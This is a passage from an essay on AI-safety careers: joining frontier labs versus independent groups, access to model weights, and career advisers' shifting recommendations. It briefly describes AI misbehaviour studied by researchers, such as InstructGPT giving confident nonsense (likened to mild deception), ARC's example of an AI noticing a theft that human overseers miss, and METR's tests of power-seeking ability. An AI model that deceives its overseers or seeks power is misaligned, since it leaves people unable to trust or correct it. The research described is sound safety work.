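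Expert 3 accepted that joining a lab has benefits, such as knowing the state of capabilities research and influencing the people who do it, but thought that the direct effect of capabilities work, which is to bring disaster closer, completely outweighed them. If all conscientious people refused to do capabilities work until alignment was in better shape, their refusal would also influence the culture of the field, and everyone who joins weakens that message. But hardly anybody notices when one graduate turns down an offer, so the first people to refuse give up their influence inside the lab and gain little outside it unless many others follow.

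Expert 3 also answered the claim that the real work on alignment can't begin until AI is more capable. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or 10 years with one, and humanity has only five years after the first AGI before somebody destroys everything. Suppose also that each step of the work depends on the one before, so adding researchers doesn't make it faster.

If the work goes at a steady pace, researchers can solve half of the problem in the five years after AGI arrives. They have to solve the other half beforehand, at the slower speed, which takes ten years. If AGI arrives *t* years after they start, they succeed only if

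*t*/20 + 5/10 ≥ 1, that is, if *t* ≥ 10.

If AGI is 12 years away, the researchers finish with a little time to spare. If capabilities work brings AGI forward by three years, they have solved 45% of the problem when it arrives and 95% when time runs out five years later, and everyone dies because the last 5% is unsolved. If they had two years after AGI instead of five, as Yudkowsky sometimes had in mind, they would have to start 16 years before it arrives.

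Expert 3 offered the figures as an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show what a defender of capabilities work has to believe. On these figures, a year of work before AGI achieves as much as six months of work after it, so someone who brings AGI forward by a year does harm unless they also lengthen the dangerous period afterwards by at least six months. This could happen because, as Expert 4 pointed out, fewer groups may be building AGI at the critical time if it comes sooner, which could make it easier for them to hold back. Researchers might also speed up well before AGI as they get better models to study, and losing a year would then do less harm than the figures suggest.

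Expert 3 allowed one exception, for capabilities advances that follow necessarily from the slowest and most important alignment work and that stay private. The team would need the ability to tell when its own system was unsafe, not just good intentions. If several teams believe they can do this, the most mistaken one determines the outcome for everyone. Since few people can identify the work that qualifies, Expert 3 recommended a simple rule of not advancing capabilities, or doing so privately if it was unavoidable.

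### The argument over shunning capabilities researchers

In 2022 a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why they kept meeting so many people who researched AI capabilities or sold AI. The poster had thought everyone in the movement agreed that such work was about the worst thing a person could do, yet found that the people doing it were welcome at parties and that others shrugged off ethical questions. The poster wanted the community to consider ostracising these people, as it might a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, and criticised 80,000 Hours for still advertising ordinary jobs at OpenAI.

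The critic believed that social pressure works. They were vegan partly because people they admired cared about animals, and they thought status within effective altruism could influence career choices in the same way. They guessed that at least a fifth of the community thought ordinary capabilities work was terrible, and were baffled that there had been no big fight about it.

Several people defended the lab employees. One said that a person who learned by doing capabilities work, and then put equal effort into safety, would probably do much more good than someone who never worked on AI. The critic asked how many people ever moved on to safety work, and suspected that most did not. Nobody gave a figure, though the defence depends on how many do.

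Another defender argued that others would do the work if worried researchers refused, and pointed to the safety teams that such researchers had set up at OpenAI and DeepMind. The critic agreed that having people on the inside seemed useful, but found it hard to imagine what a similarly worried scientist at the Manhattan Project could have done to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

Other replies were about tactics. The safety community was much smaller than the capabilities community, so researchers it shunned would have plenty of other friends and might turn against alignment work altogether. Scott Alexander had a similar worry about hostility towards the labs. One defender conceded that capabilities work might be among the most harmful things a person can do directly, but thought it was also among the most valuable as training. Until people could learn as much by working on alignment itself,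 this person thought tolerance was better than ostracism.

The critic then suggested that people who took capabilities jobs for good reasons could make specific promises in advance. Members of a cryptocurrency investment group the critic ran had done this, promising to give away everything they made above $2 million after tax. The community could withhold its trust from people who made no such promise, which would help separate those training for safety work from those who enjoy the job and the salary. The critic admitted it was harder to say what the promise should be when it wasn't about money.

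One of the defenders was Richard Ngo, who had joined OpenAI in 2021. The critic described Ngo's reasoning as a trade in which the community tolerates five capabilities researchers for every safety researcher it gains. Four years later, when someone in the thread asked for his thoughts, Ngo replied that the critic had been "significantly closer to the correct position than I was". He did not endorse ostracism, however. He wrote that it would have been better still to ask what people meant by alignment research and capabilities research, and whether anyone could distinguish the two clearly enough to decide whom to shun.

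In *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the field, Ngo blamed the alignment community for its extreme fear of criticising powerful people. He could name only a few notable public discussions of the AI companies' role before ChatGPT, among them Hoffman's post and a later one by Adam Shimi. On rereading Shimi's post, Ngo was horrified to find that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI. If he is right that such discussions were rare, there was hardly any open debate in which the case for refusing could have lost.

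Ngo's change of mind is notable because he had worked at a lab and had defended others who did, but it is still one person's hindsight. He also said he was not confident that speeding up AI had been bad for the world, since he did not think he could reliably work out consequences on that scale. He can't know what the labs would have done if more people had refused to join.

### MIRI's advice in 2025

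MIRI eventually gave up the strategy it had announced in 2018. Readers of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the shift from technical research towards policy and outreach. One reasoned that if researchers can't speed up alignment, somebody has to slow down capabilities. In June 2025 Joe Rogero, of MIRI's communications team, applied the same thinking to careers in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*. Several promising software engineers had asked him whether they should work at one of these labs, and he always told them no.

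His advice covered safety jobs as well. He thought most safety work at the labs helped them continue building larger models, or gave them an excuse to, while the hard problems of alignment remained unsolved. One of his examples was RLHF, which had been a breakthrough for marketable chatbots. He credited Anthropic and DeepMind with important alignment research, but expected them to use whatever they could of it to advance capabilities. A researcher who found something important might also have signed an agreement not to take it outside the company.

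Rogero had even less faith in inside influence. An employee who gained power would still have to keep their own views and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. He thought that people had already tried this at OpenAI and that "the incentives won", since many of its safety-focused staff had left. But their departures alone don't show whether they achieved anything before leaving.

By 2025 the labs' growing secrecy had become an argument for joining them. Only insiders might know when an AI was about to become dangerous, so somebody had to be there to raise the alarm. Rogero had some sympathy with this but thought it would rarely work. Labs keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, and some people already inside had said privately that they would speak out, so a newcomer was unlikely to learn anything before they did. A person can usually blow the whistle only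 once, and there may be no single moment when the evidence becomes clear enough to convince a politician.

Rogero had once accepted the training argument. He changed his mind when a colleague pointed out that the labs' standards had become so high that anyone who can get hired to do machine-learning research at one is probably already good enough to do it elsewhere. Ziegler, by contrast, had got his job at OpenAI after six weeks of preparation. The argument was therefore much stronger for a beginner in 2018 than in 2025, although some skills, such as training the largest models, may still be hard to learn outside a lab.

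Rogero recommended policy work above all, then research at independent organisations. One reader thought he opposed alignment research in general. Rogero answered that he supported many kinds of it, even though he expected most of them to fail. He added that many would advance capabilities very little or not at all. He objected to doing alignment research at companies trying to build AGI.

The case for refusing had broadened since 2017. Hoffman thought the labs' research was probably irrelevant to superintelligence, whereas Rogero thought superintelligence was every leading lab's strategy. Soares had praised a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky would have worked with a closed group at DeepMind. Rogero thought a lab could earn recruits, at least in principle, if it could notice that its alignment efforts were failing and would then stop building larger models until it understood more.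 He thought every major lab, including Anthropic, failed this test.

Many people concerned about AI safety have still gone to work at Anthropic. Ngo has repeated a claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that most of effective altruism's AI safety talent now works there. Ngo had not checked the claim but thought it "not too far off", and he found it very plausible that the rest of the movement would end up mainly supplying the company with recruits.

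## Working outside the labs, and whether safety research needs a lab's models

Joe Rogero's next suggestion for promising engineers, after policy work, was research at an independent organisation. There were a handful of these in 2015 and about twenty independent groups and projects by 2022, though most were tiny. People who joined one avoided the charge of helping to build AGI, but they faced the objection that the labs had the most capable AI systems, and that it is hard to make a system safe without being able to study it.

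### Where outsiders worked

The main employers outside the labs appeared in this order:

- 2000: MIRI, whose work was mainly mathematical. It had 11 research staff in 2022.
- 2005: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which studied many risks besides AI. It had about 20 people in 2022, of whom about three worked on the incentives of AI systems.
- 2016: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, with about 20 professors, students and staff on a wide range of projects.
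- April 2021: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. It had three researchers, who mostly did theory.
- 2021: Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that ran alignment experiments on real models. It had 12 to 15 research staff a year later.

The staff numbers are best guesses by Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview that took them about 75 hours. They also listed several university groups, such as Jacob Steinhardt's, with nine PhD students and postdocs, and David Krueger's, with seven students, but said they didn't know most of the academic work. By their estimates, MIRI, CHAI, ARC and Redwood together had just under 50 researchers, compared with 50 to 55 people working on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind. The outside groups were therefore a substantial part of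 the field, though each was small.

MIRI and CHAI, both outside the labs, were also cheap to run. MIRI spent about $7.5 million in 2020 and CHAI about $1.25 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI would have covered four years of MIRI's spending at its 2020 rate.

A good programmer with no research ideas of their own had few alternatives to working in a lab. The career guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) distinguished people who choose and lead research projects from people who carry them out. Leaders of experimental projects could work at a university, a nonprofit or a lab. Engineers who carried out other people's experiments usually had to look to DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood or a similar organization. For theory, the guide listed ARC as the only known employer of people who carry out others' projects.

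### What a lab can offer a safety researcher

"Access" can mean several things, and different kinds of research need different ones.

A trained model consists of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A researcher who has the weights can watch what happens inside the model as it works, alter parts of it or train it further. Without them, a researcher can only send the model text and read the replies, if the company allows it. That is enough to test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network arrives at its answers, requires the weights.

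Some questions require control of training as well. Researchers have to train and compare several versions of a model to find out when an unwanted behavior appears, or whether a different reward would have prevented it. Work on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more data, larger models and more computing power, also takes many training runs. Anthropic did this kind of work, and few outsiders could have paid for it.

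A rich enough nonprofit could in principle buy computing power. One anonymous participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* thought compute was "not too hard" to obtain, and that five trustworthy people who knew machine learning could also be found. Yudkowsky was less sure about the people. Asked whether Redwood could host the closed projects he had in mind, he said he hadn't ruled it out, but that to his knowledge Redwood had not yet shown the skill needed to build even GPT-3.

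Models too large for a single chip need special software to train and run, and the engineers who could write it mostly worked at labs. The 2022 guide called academia a generally poor place to learn this sort of engineering, because a student's peers probably aren't excellent engineers and the supervisor probably won't invest much in teaching it.

Insiders also see results before they are published, and some that never are. This helps researchers avoid working on problems that the next model will make irrelevant, and it matters even more to anyone who wants to warn the public about a particular system.

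A mathematician trying to define what it means for a machine to have a goal needs none of these things. An interpretability researcher needs a model's weights, but not necessarily the newest model's. The case for joining a lab is strongest for someone who wants to change how the largest models are trained, since only the people training them can do that.

### The argument of June 2022

Some people went further and argued that alignment research needs more capable models to exist, so capabilities research helps it. Kaj Sotala raised this view on LessWrong in June 2022, in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*. He had given up research on AI strategy because so much depended on what AGI would look like, and one wrong assumption about it might make a whole paper worthless.

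Sotala thought that researchers were in a better position to work on alignment after the arrival of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Redwood was running experiments on language models in the hope that the lessons would carry over to more dangerous systems, which it could not have done ten years earlier. He also pointed to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, which produced confident nonsense when it lacked an answer. That gave safety researchers a concrete, mild case of something like deception to study, and it gave ordinary developers a commercial reason to work on the problem, because customers want answers they can trust.

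The part of Sotala's argument that would justify speeding up AI was about timing. He expected capabilities research to go more slowly at the time than it would later, when computers were faster and neuroscience had advanced. If people put the research off, progress might come in a rush and leave no time to learn from each step. Doing it early would spread the same progress over more years.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, agreed that people needed to understand how AGI works but denied that most capabilities research tried to find out. He compared this research to engine design. A designer learns very little from seeing a new engine run surprisingly well, and would learn far more by opening it up and fitting it with thermometers and pressure sensors. Sotala replied that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet.

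Another commenter thought the question depended entirely on whether capabilities research now would make AGI arrive more gradually. If it only makes AGI arrive sooner, the effect is the same as putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years. The commenter saw no large obstacle to AGI other than capabilities research itself, and guessed that existing hardware was already good enough. If so, there is no later rush to avoid by advancing capabilities now. A passage quoted in the LessWrong thread *What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help make us safer?* raised a related difficulty, that Sotala's argument depends on guessing which bottlenecks researchers will hit, and in what order, for both safety and capabilities.

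A third commenter offered a choice that makes the disagreement easier to see. Is it better to have ten years to work on alignment, with the kind of AI that will become AGI visible only in the last two, or six years with it visible throughout? Suppose a year of work before researchers can see it is worth a fraction *r* of a year afterwards. The first option gives 8*r* + 2 years' worth of work and the second gives 6, so the longer wait is better if

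8*r* + 2 > 6, that is, if *r* > ½.

In Expert 3's illustrative figures for 80,000 Hours, *r* is exactly ½. People will choose the six years if they think early work is mostly guesswork, or the ten if they think it lays the foundations.

Even if Sotala was right about the past, the argument was weaker by 2022 than in 2015. As someone noted in reply, capable language models already existed, and researchers could learn plenty from them without any further advance. The argument also doesn't show that safety researchers should join a lab, since Redwood, Sotala's main example, was an outside group that studied language models without having to advance the state of the art itself.

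### What outsiders could and couldn't do

ARC's first technical report, in December 2021, described a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and the work needed no AI model. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the lens, the AI might detect the theft even though everything still looked fine to the people watching. ARC asked how to train a second model, a "reporter", to give people the information the first one has.

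The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions people can already answer, but a reporter that has only learned what a person watching the camera would believe will do just as well in training. Thomas and Eli explained that this may even be easier to learn, because a human's picture of the world is simpler than the AI's. Such a reporter differs from a truthful one only when people are wrong, which is when the answer matters. Thomas wasn't sure that a solution existed even in theory, but he thought the problem was one of the most promising to work on. Christiano's team could state the problem without access to any lab's models, though he had spent years at OpenAI thinking about related questions.

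Redwood needed models, but not the best ones. Its researchers wanted a program that would continue a story without ever describing someone getting hurt. They trained a classifier to reject violent continuations, had people search for passages that fooled it, and retrained it on those passages. In 2022 they reported that this roughly doubled the time people needed to find another failure. People could still find one in under an hour, far short of the reliability Redwood had hoped for. The models were small and freely available. A lab's larger models might have done better, but the small ones were enough to test the method. The paper's lead author, Daniel Ziegler, had learned to do this kind of research on OpenAI's safety team, so in his case, at least, joining a lab provided the training that defenders of the choice said it would.

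Outsiders could also test some models whose internals they couldn't inspect. In 2021 researchers at FHI and OpenAI wrote questions that invite popular misconceptions, and found that larger language models often gave more false answers than smaller ones. Anyone allowed to query the models could have run this test. Even some of OpenAI's best-known interpretability work used an image-recognition network that Google had made public.

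InstructGPT would have been very hard to make outside a lab. OpenAI had GPT-3's weights, the computing power to train the model further and the money to pay people to rate its answers. Outsiders did not get the weights of a language model of similar size until May 2022, two years after GPT-3, when Meta offered one to researchers. Before then, a university group could invent a training method and test it on a small model, but not on a large one.

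Outsiders also risked working on the wrong kind of system. CHAI's best-known idea is a game in which a person and an AI both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Because the AI is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to ask and to accept correction. Thomas thought this might make sense for some other kind of AI, but he put the chance that deep learning would scale to AGI at about 95%. The game doesn't explain how to get a deep-learning system to care about the person's reward in the first place. He also thought that Anthropic's work on making language models helpful, honest and harmless missed the core problems, so in his view being inside a lab didn't guarantee that a researcher chose the right problem either.

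### Leech's estimate of what academia contributes

The groups above are small because they include only people who set out to make advanced AI safe. Gavin Leech, a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that this leaves out thousands of academics who work on problems such as making AI systems robust to noise or showing how they reach decisions. Few of these academics think about AGI, but some of their results might help to align it.

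Leech started with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and then estimated the share of their work that is relevant:

*R* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*).

Here *C* is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities and *S* the share that goes into making present systems safe. *CS* is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps make present systems safe, and *SL* is the fraction of that present-day safety work that also helps with AGI. Multiplying *R* by the size of the field gives the equivalent number of relevant researchers. Leech then treated each unit of their work as 80% less effective than one aimed directly at AGI.

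The answer can be large even if nearly all academic work is irrelevant, because there are so many academics. With 90,000 academics and invented percentages of 80% for *C*, 5% for *CS*, 2% for *S* and 10% for *SL*, *R* is 0.6%, or 540 people, who count as 108 after the discount. That is close to the number of researchers covered by one review of AI safety research in 2019, which was about 110, most of them in or near effective altruism.

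However, *SL* multiplies both halves of the formula, so the estimate is proportional to it. If *SL* is 1% rather than 10%, the 108 become 11. Leech knew that people in the field disagree about *SL* more than about anything else in the formula. He wrote that relevance would be near zero if present-day and long-term safety turned out to be separate kinds of problem. He was confident that academia made a notable contribution, but not in any particular figure, and he warned readers not to trust his model's averages.

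He was cautious in other respects. He left out industry, every academic field except computer science, and the university groups that were explicitly working on AGI. He also ignored academia's advantages, such as senior people who can supervise juniors, influence over students and policy, and access to government money.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-founded Redwood the following year, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought that alignment "probably requires really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else would seldom help with the core problems. He estimated that explicit safety researchers did about 70% of the valuable work, which implies a discount of about 91% rather than 80% on the invented figures above. He also pointed out a tension in Leech's evidence. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, but rated two from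 explicit safety research in 2019 alone as more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only those he had happened across.

Another commenter compared the situation to animal welfare. A huge academic field studies animals, and some of its findings are relevant to their suffering, but the commenter thought it would be odd to conclude from this that animal welfare is not neglected.

For someone choosing where to work, the commenters' doubts matter more than Leech's total. If useful results mostly come from people aiming for them, a PhD on a loosely related subject is much less useful than one with a supervisor who cares about alignment. Shlegeris had the impression that most safety researchers in academia had supervisors without very good ideas about alignment.

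### Who outsiders depend on

Outside groups don't answer to a lab, but they do answer to their funders, and in this field they often shared one. Open Philanthropy funded Redwood, MIRI and CHAI, and it held a seat on OpenAI's board until 2021. An employee of one of these nonprofits who said OpenAI was doing harm was also criticising their own funder's judgement. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy punished anyone for this, and it kept funding MIRI, but a researcher with one likely source of money still had a reason to be careful about such criticism.

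Relying on a few rich donors is risky even when they are tolerant. The founders of the crypto exchange FTX had set up a large fund that supported AI safety among other causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and some of the fund's grantees never received money they had been promised. Large crypto donations had, however, left MIRI with several years' spending in reserve.

MIRI had reserves, but its programmers' positions were still not secure. In December 2020 it announced that the projects it had recruited them for had been a disappointment and that it was winding down that work, and most of the programmers left. Being part of a university did not guarantee stability either. In 2021 Oxford was not allowing FHI to raise money, and in 2024 it closed the institute.

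Redwood could work with public models, but a group that wants to test a lab's newest system before release needs the lab's permission. The lab can refuse, or decide how long the test lasts and what the testers may see, so the group has an incentive to stay on good terms with the company it is examining.

The table compares typical conditions, and individual jobs vary a good deal.

| | Safety team at a lab | Independent nonprofit | University group |
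|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, training runs, large-scale computing power, unpublished results | Public models and paid services; more if a lab agrees | The same, usually with less computing power |
| Freedom to publish | The company decides | The group decides; MIRI chose secrecy | High, and careers depend on publishing |
| Freedom to criticise labs | Low in public, higher in private | High, but at some risk to funding and access | Highest for tenured professors, less so with corporate funding |
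| Influence on labs | Direct, at least over the team's own work | Through methods, tests and public argument | Through methods, students and advice to governments |
| Pay | Highest | Usually well below a lab's | Low for students, moderate for professors |
| Job security | Good while the company wants the team | Depends on a few donors | High with tenure, otherwise a fixed term |

### The access gap in 2025 and 2026

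Outsiders can now get much closer to the frontier, because several companies publish the weights of very capable models. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. By comparison, outsiders had waited two years for an equivalent of GPT-3. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2.

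The lag is not shrinking, though. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months and 7 points, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The lag also varies with the task. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Epoch AI compares models that people outside the labs can test, so it can't measure how far outsiders are behind the labs' unreleased models.

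For most of the research Sotala had in mind, four months hardly matters. An interpretability researcher with open weights can study a model far more capable than any that existed in 2022, as long as someone pays for the machines to run it. This greatly weakens the claim that safety researchers must join a lab to have something worth studying. However, researchers cannot use open weights to rerun or alter a lab's own training, or to learn much about whether a particular closed model is safe.

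A delay of a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems start doing alignment research themselves. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike proposed building models just good enough to take over this work. Commenters noted that such models would have to be capable of the research without being dangerous, and would have to exist before anyone built one too dangerous to control. Some forecasters now expect a critical period of 6 to 12 months in which most alignment work will happen. An outsider four months behind would miss between a third and two thirds of it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the forecast and the assumption that model capability is the main limit on alignment research. If it is right, a lab's head start matters less.

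Testing closed models still depends on what each company allows. In 2022, Beth Barnes was working at ARC on ways to measure how close a language model was to being able to seek power, so that people could judge whether a lab could safely build a larger one. Her team tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but OpenAI did not let them train the model further or see the final version. The team later became a separate nonprofit, METR. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR more access, including to the model's written reasoning. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

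## What career advisers told people to do

80,000 Hours advised many of the people choosing between a lab and an outside group, most of whom were students or early in their careers. From 2015 onwards it told them that a lab could be a good place to work. At first it warned them that they might damage their own careers or make the subject look silly, and years later it warned that the job itself might do harm.

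### The advice of 2015 to 2017

80,000 Hours published *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* in December 2015, the month OpenAI launched, after talking to leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. It told readers they could work in industry, at a university or at a nonprofit. It said that economists, philosophers and historians could study strategy or forecast AI progress, and that technical work required the ability to do well in a top-20 graduate programme in computer science or mathematics.

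The only risk in this summary was to people's careers, since other academics did not yet respect the field. 80,000 Hours added that anyone who left would have good fallback options, especially in the technology industry. Someone who trains for AI safety and then moves to the technology industry may well end up making AI more capable, but 80,000 Hours did not count this as a downside.

In the organisation's 2017 profile of AI risk, Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10% and estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on preventing one. He listed the ten most significant organisations, including DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI as well as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and called them all good places to work. He noted that DeepMind had staff working on safety, but he did not limit his recommendation to that team.

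Wiblin said OpenAI was founded to research how to make AI safe and to share the results. He did not mention that most of its research was on capabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom 80,000 Hours had consulted for the profile, later recalled that he had seen OpenAI as mainly a capabilities organisation from the start.

The 2017 profile's warnings about doing harm concerned what people said. Someone who promoted AI as a strategic advantage without discussing cooperation could make an arms race more likely, and sensational claims could discredit the whole subject. The profile did not warn that taking a job at Google Brain could do harm, and Wiblin suggested rising through the ranks at Google or in the US military to promote concern for AI safety there.

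In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage (2017) gave separate advice to people with a background in law, politics or economics. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought it was unclear which policies advanced AI would require or who would carry them out. He therefore advised readers to gain experience and rise as high as they could in a government or a major AI company, so that they could act later. He suggested that those who wanted to put policies into practice have Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI high on their list. Wiblin (2017), who introduced Brundage to listeners in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, raised among other problems how to stop organisations from releasing a system too early for fear of a competitor, which Brundage's readers might work on as employees of one of those organisations.

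The guide now also includes a narrower recommendation, in which Brundage and 80,000 Hours are "only confident" about DeepMind roles in safety, ethics, policy and security, and about jobs on OpenAI's policy, safety and security teams. They set no such limit for Google Brain. 80,000 Hours has edited the guide since 2017, and its reading list includes an article from 2022, so these limits may have been added years after the rest was written. Wiblin's 2017 list, which has no such limits, also suggests that they were added later.

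Career advisers also recommended work outside the labs. In January 2019, after talking to officials and congressional staff, 80,000 Hours urged a significant number of people to build expertise for AI policy work in the US government.

### The reasoning behind it

80,000 Hours thought about AI jobs much as it did other jobs. It expected most people to achieve little directly early in their careers, so it advised them to build career capital (skills, contacts and a reputation they could use later). It also told them to look for personal fit (work they were likely to be unusually good at) and to consider replaceability (what would happen if someone else took the job instead).

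Together, these ideas can favour a lab job even for a beginner who thinks the lab is making the world less safe. The beginner learns a lot but contributes little, and another applicant would have contributed about the same.

In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in March 2018, Jan Leike recommended getting research skills first, through a PhD or something like Google Brain's residency programme. He worked on DeepMind's safety team, which could not find enough people who cared about safety and had a PhD in machine learning or equivalent experience. He said that people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed. He advised them to switch to safety once they were confident in their skills, perhaps late in a PhD or after it.

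Leike thought people worried too much about doing capabilities research in the meantime. He also disliked the term "AI safety" because it suggested that other AI research was unsafe, "which is not true". Learning first is easy to recommend if one holds these views. Someone who thinks ordinary AI research brings a catastrophe closer would need a further argument to recommend it.

80,000 Hours ran other interviews with lab employees in 2018. It advertised one with Paul Christiano as an account of how OpenAI was "developing real solutions" to the alignment problem. Another featured Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, and Daniel Ziegler, who was an encouraging example for programmers without a PhD. These guests knew the work well, but they had all taken lab jobs, so listeners heard less from people who had turned one down.

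### Would people actually move to safety?

Ziegler started on a safety team. Many others planned to do capabilities work first and move to safety later. Whether this plan helps depends on how many of them move and how much they learn.

Suppose someone does capabilities work for three years and then has ten more years in which safety work would still help. They move to safety after the first three years with probability *p*, and otherwise stay in capabilities. Count a year of safety work as one unit of good, and a year of capabilities work as *h* units of harm. On average, the plan does more good than harm if

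10*p* − 3*h* − 10(1 − *p*)*h* > 0.

The plan is worthwhile if more than about 12% of people move to safety work, assuming a year of capabilities work does a tenth as much harm as a year of safety work does good. If the harm and the good are equal, more than 65% need to move.

So far the comparison has been with staying out of AI altogether, but some people could have gone straight into safety work with less training. If they had been half as productive for all thirteen years, they would have done 6.5 units of good. Learning first does more good than that only if more than 71% of people later move to safety work, even at the lower figure for harm. These numbers are invented, but they show why the plan suits people who need the training to get safety work much better than people who don't.

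There were reasons to expect many people to stay where they were. Leike assured listeners that anyone with a machine-learning PhD who couldn't find safety work, or no longer wanted it, would easily get a comfortable, well-paid job. That helps someone whose plan fails, but it also means that the people best qualified to move must turn down the most money. In the anonymous survey that 80,000 Hours later published, Expert 1 described the "inertia" of a comfortable capabilities role, in which a person keeps getting promoted and never gets round to the most important safety work.

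An online guide for programmers, *How can I do machine learning programming work*, gives a similar warning to people who keep doing harmful work because of a "vague plan" to stay in machine learning. It suggests that they try to join their employer's alignment team or, if they see no way to move, save money to donate or to fund time off for their own projects. But by 2024, 80,000 Hours had heard of companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing roles to apply for other roles instead.

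In 2023, 80,000 Hours recommended lab jobs as a way to gain career capital, but it gave no figure for how many people had moved from capabilities to safety work. Neither did the people who argued in 2022 over shunning capabilities researchers. To measure this, someone would have to follow people who took capabilities jobs intending to switch, and check where they worked five years later. Looking only at successes would be misleading, because people who switched appear on safety teams and podcasts, while those who never did are hard to distinguish from other engineers at a company like Google.

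### The first warnings about lab jobs

The organisation had become more worried by August 2022, when it published *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. It now estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century at around 10%, the top of Wiblin's earlier range for the broader category of serious catastrophe. About 300 people were working directly on the problem, at least three times his figure for 2017.

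The same year, 80,000 Hours warned in its review of software engineering careers that engineers might accidentally increase the risk by speeding up AI development. It wasn't sure which projects to avoid, and experts had told it that most work outside safety was unlikely to do harm. One reader found the passage confusing because it came right after a paragraph about safety work, so the warning seemed to apply to that work.

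After most of OpenAI's safety team had left for Anthropic, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked people not to work on capabilities at all, and especially not at OpenAI or DeepMind. The commenter thought that few jobs did as much harm, and that effective altruism had already done great harm by supplying people for them. The commenter exempted DeepMind's safety team and some of the people who had worked on OpenAI's, but had heard only negative things about people in other roles who had tried to make their lab safer, and doubted that an ordinary engineer could change such an organisation.

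Another reader was surprised by how much the best-informed people had changed their minds about OpenAI and DeepMind in a few years, and had trouble finding out why. Someone without friends in the field would have had even more trouble. A student could still find the 2017 recommendations online long after some of the experts had privately dropped them.

### The anonymous survey

Benjamin Hilton wrote up the anonymous survey for 80,000 Hours. A rough count of the eleven replies, from 22 people asked, looks like this:

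| Answer | Experts |
|---|---|
| Against, with narrow exceptions | 3, 5 and 9 |
| Sceptical by default | 7 |
| It depends on the role or the person | 1, 4, 6 and 11 |
| In favour, mostly with precautions | 2, 8 and 10 |

Another reader might count differently. Expert 2 was mainly defending safety methods that also advance capabilities, such as amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them supervise more capable ones. That is a much narrower position than recommending any engineering job at OpenAI. Expert 7 wrote only one sentence, and conceded that some capabilities research is worth doing if it brings a large enough benefit of another kind.

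The count also exaggerates how much the experts disagreed. All three opponents made exceptions for some jobs that involve AI, and nobody recommended lab jobs in general without some condition. Expert 9, who was against most capabilities work, thought the team and the kind of work mattered as well as the employer, because some labs with a bad reputation had teams that cared about alignment and probably did good, while some labs that talked a lot about safety had large teams speeding up capabilities.

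80,000 Hours thought the answers probably gave a reasonable picture of the range of views among the people it had in mind. The survey can show that well-informed people disagreed, and why, but not how many experts held each view. The organisation picked the 22 people partly because they disagreed, and half of them did not answer. Depending on the missing replies, the share of the 22 in favour could have been anywhere from 14% to 64%. Even a full set of replies would reveal little about opinion across the whole field, because 80,000 Hours did not choose the 22 at random.

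### Which jobs the experts would accept

Expert 1, who wished the labs would slow down a little, told applicants to ask specifically about a lab's safety teams rather than assume that their only choices were a pure capabilities role or no role. Expert 1 also said that employees could often shift their roles towards safety projects, where they would probably learn more that was useful for later safety work.

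Expert 1 objected to fundraising and publicity jobs partly because they teach few skills that someone could use in a safety-only project. The usual excuse for taking a harmful job early in a career, that it is good training, therefore doesn't apply.

Expert 4 thought the considerations on each side were about equally strong, so nobody should be confident of the answer. Without knowing more about a person, Expert 4 would guess that they should take a capabilities role to build skills, provided they kept in touch with people worried about AI and kept reading about the risk. Expert 4 favoured lobbying from inside only for people in very senior roles, so on this advice a new graduate could join a lab to learn but should not expect to change it.

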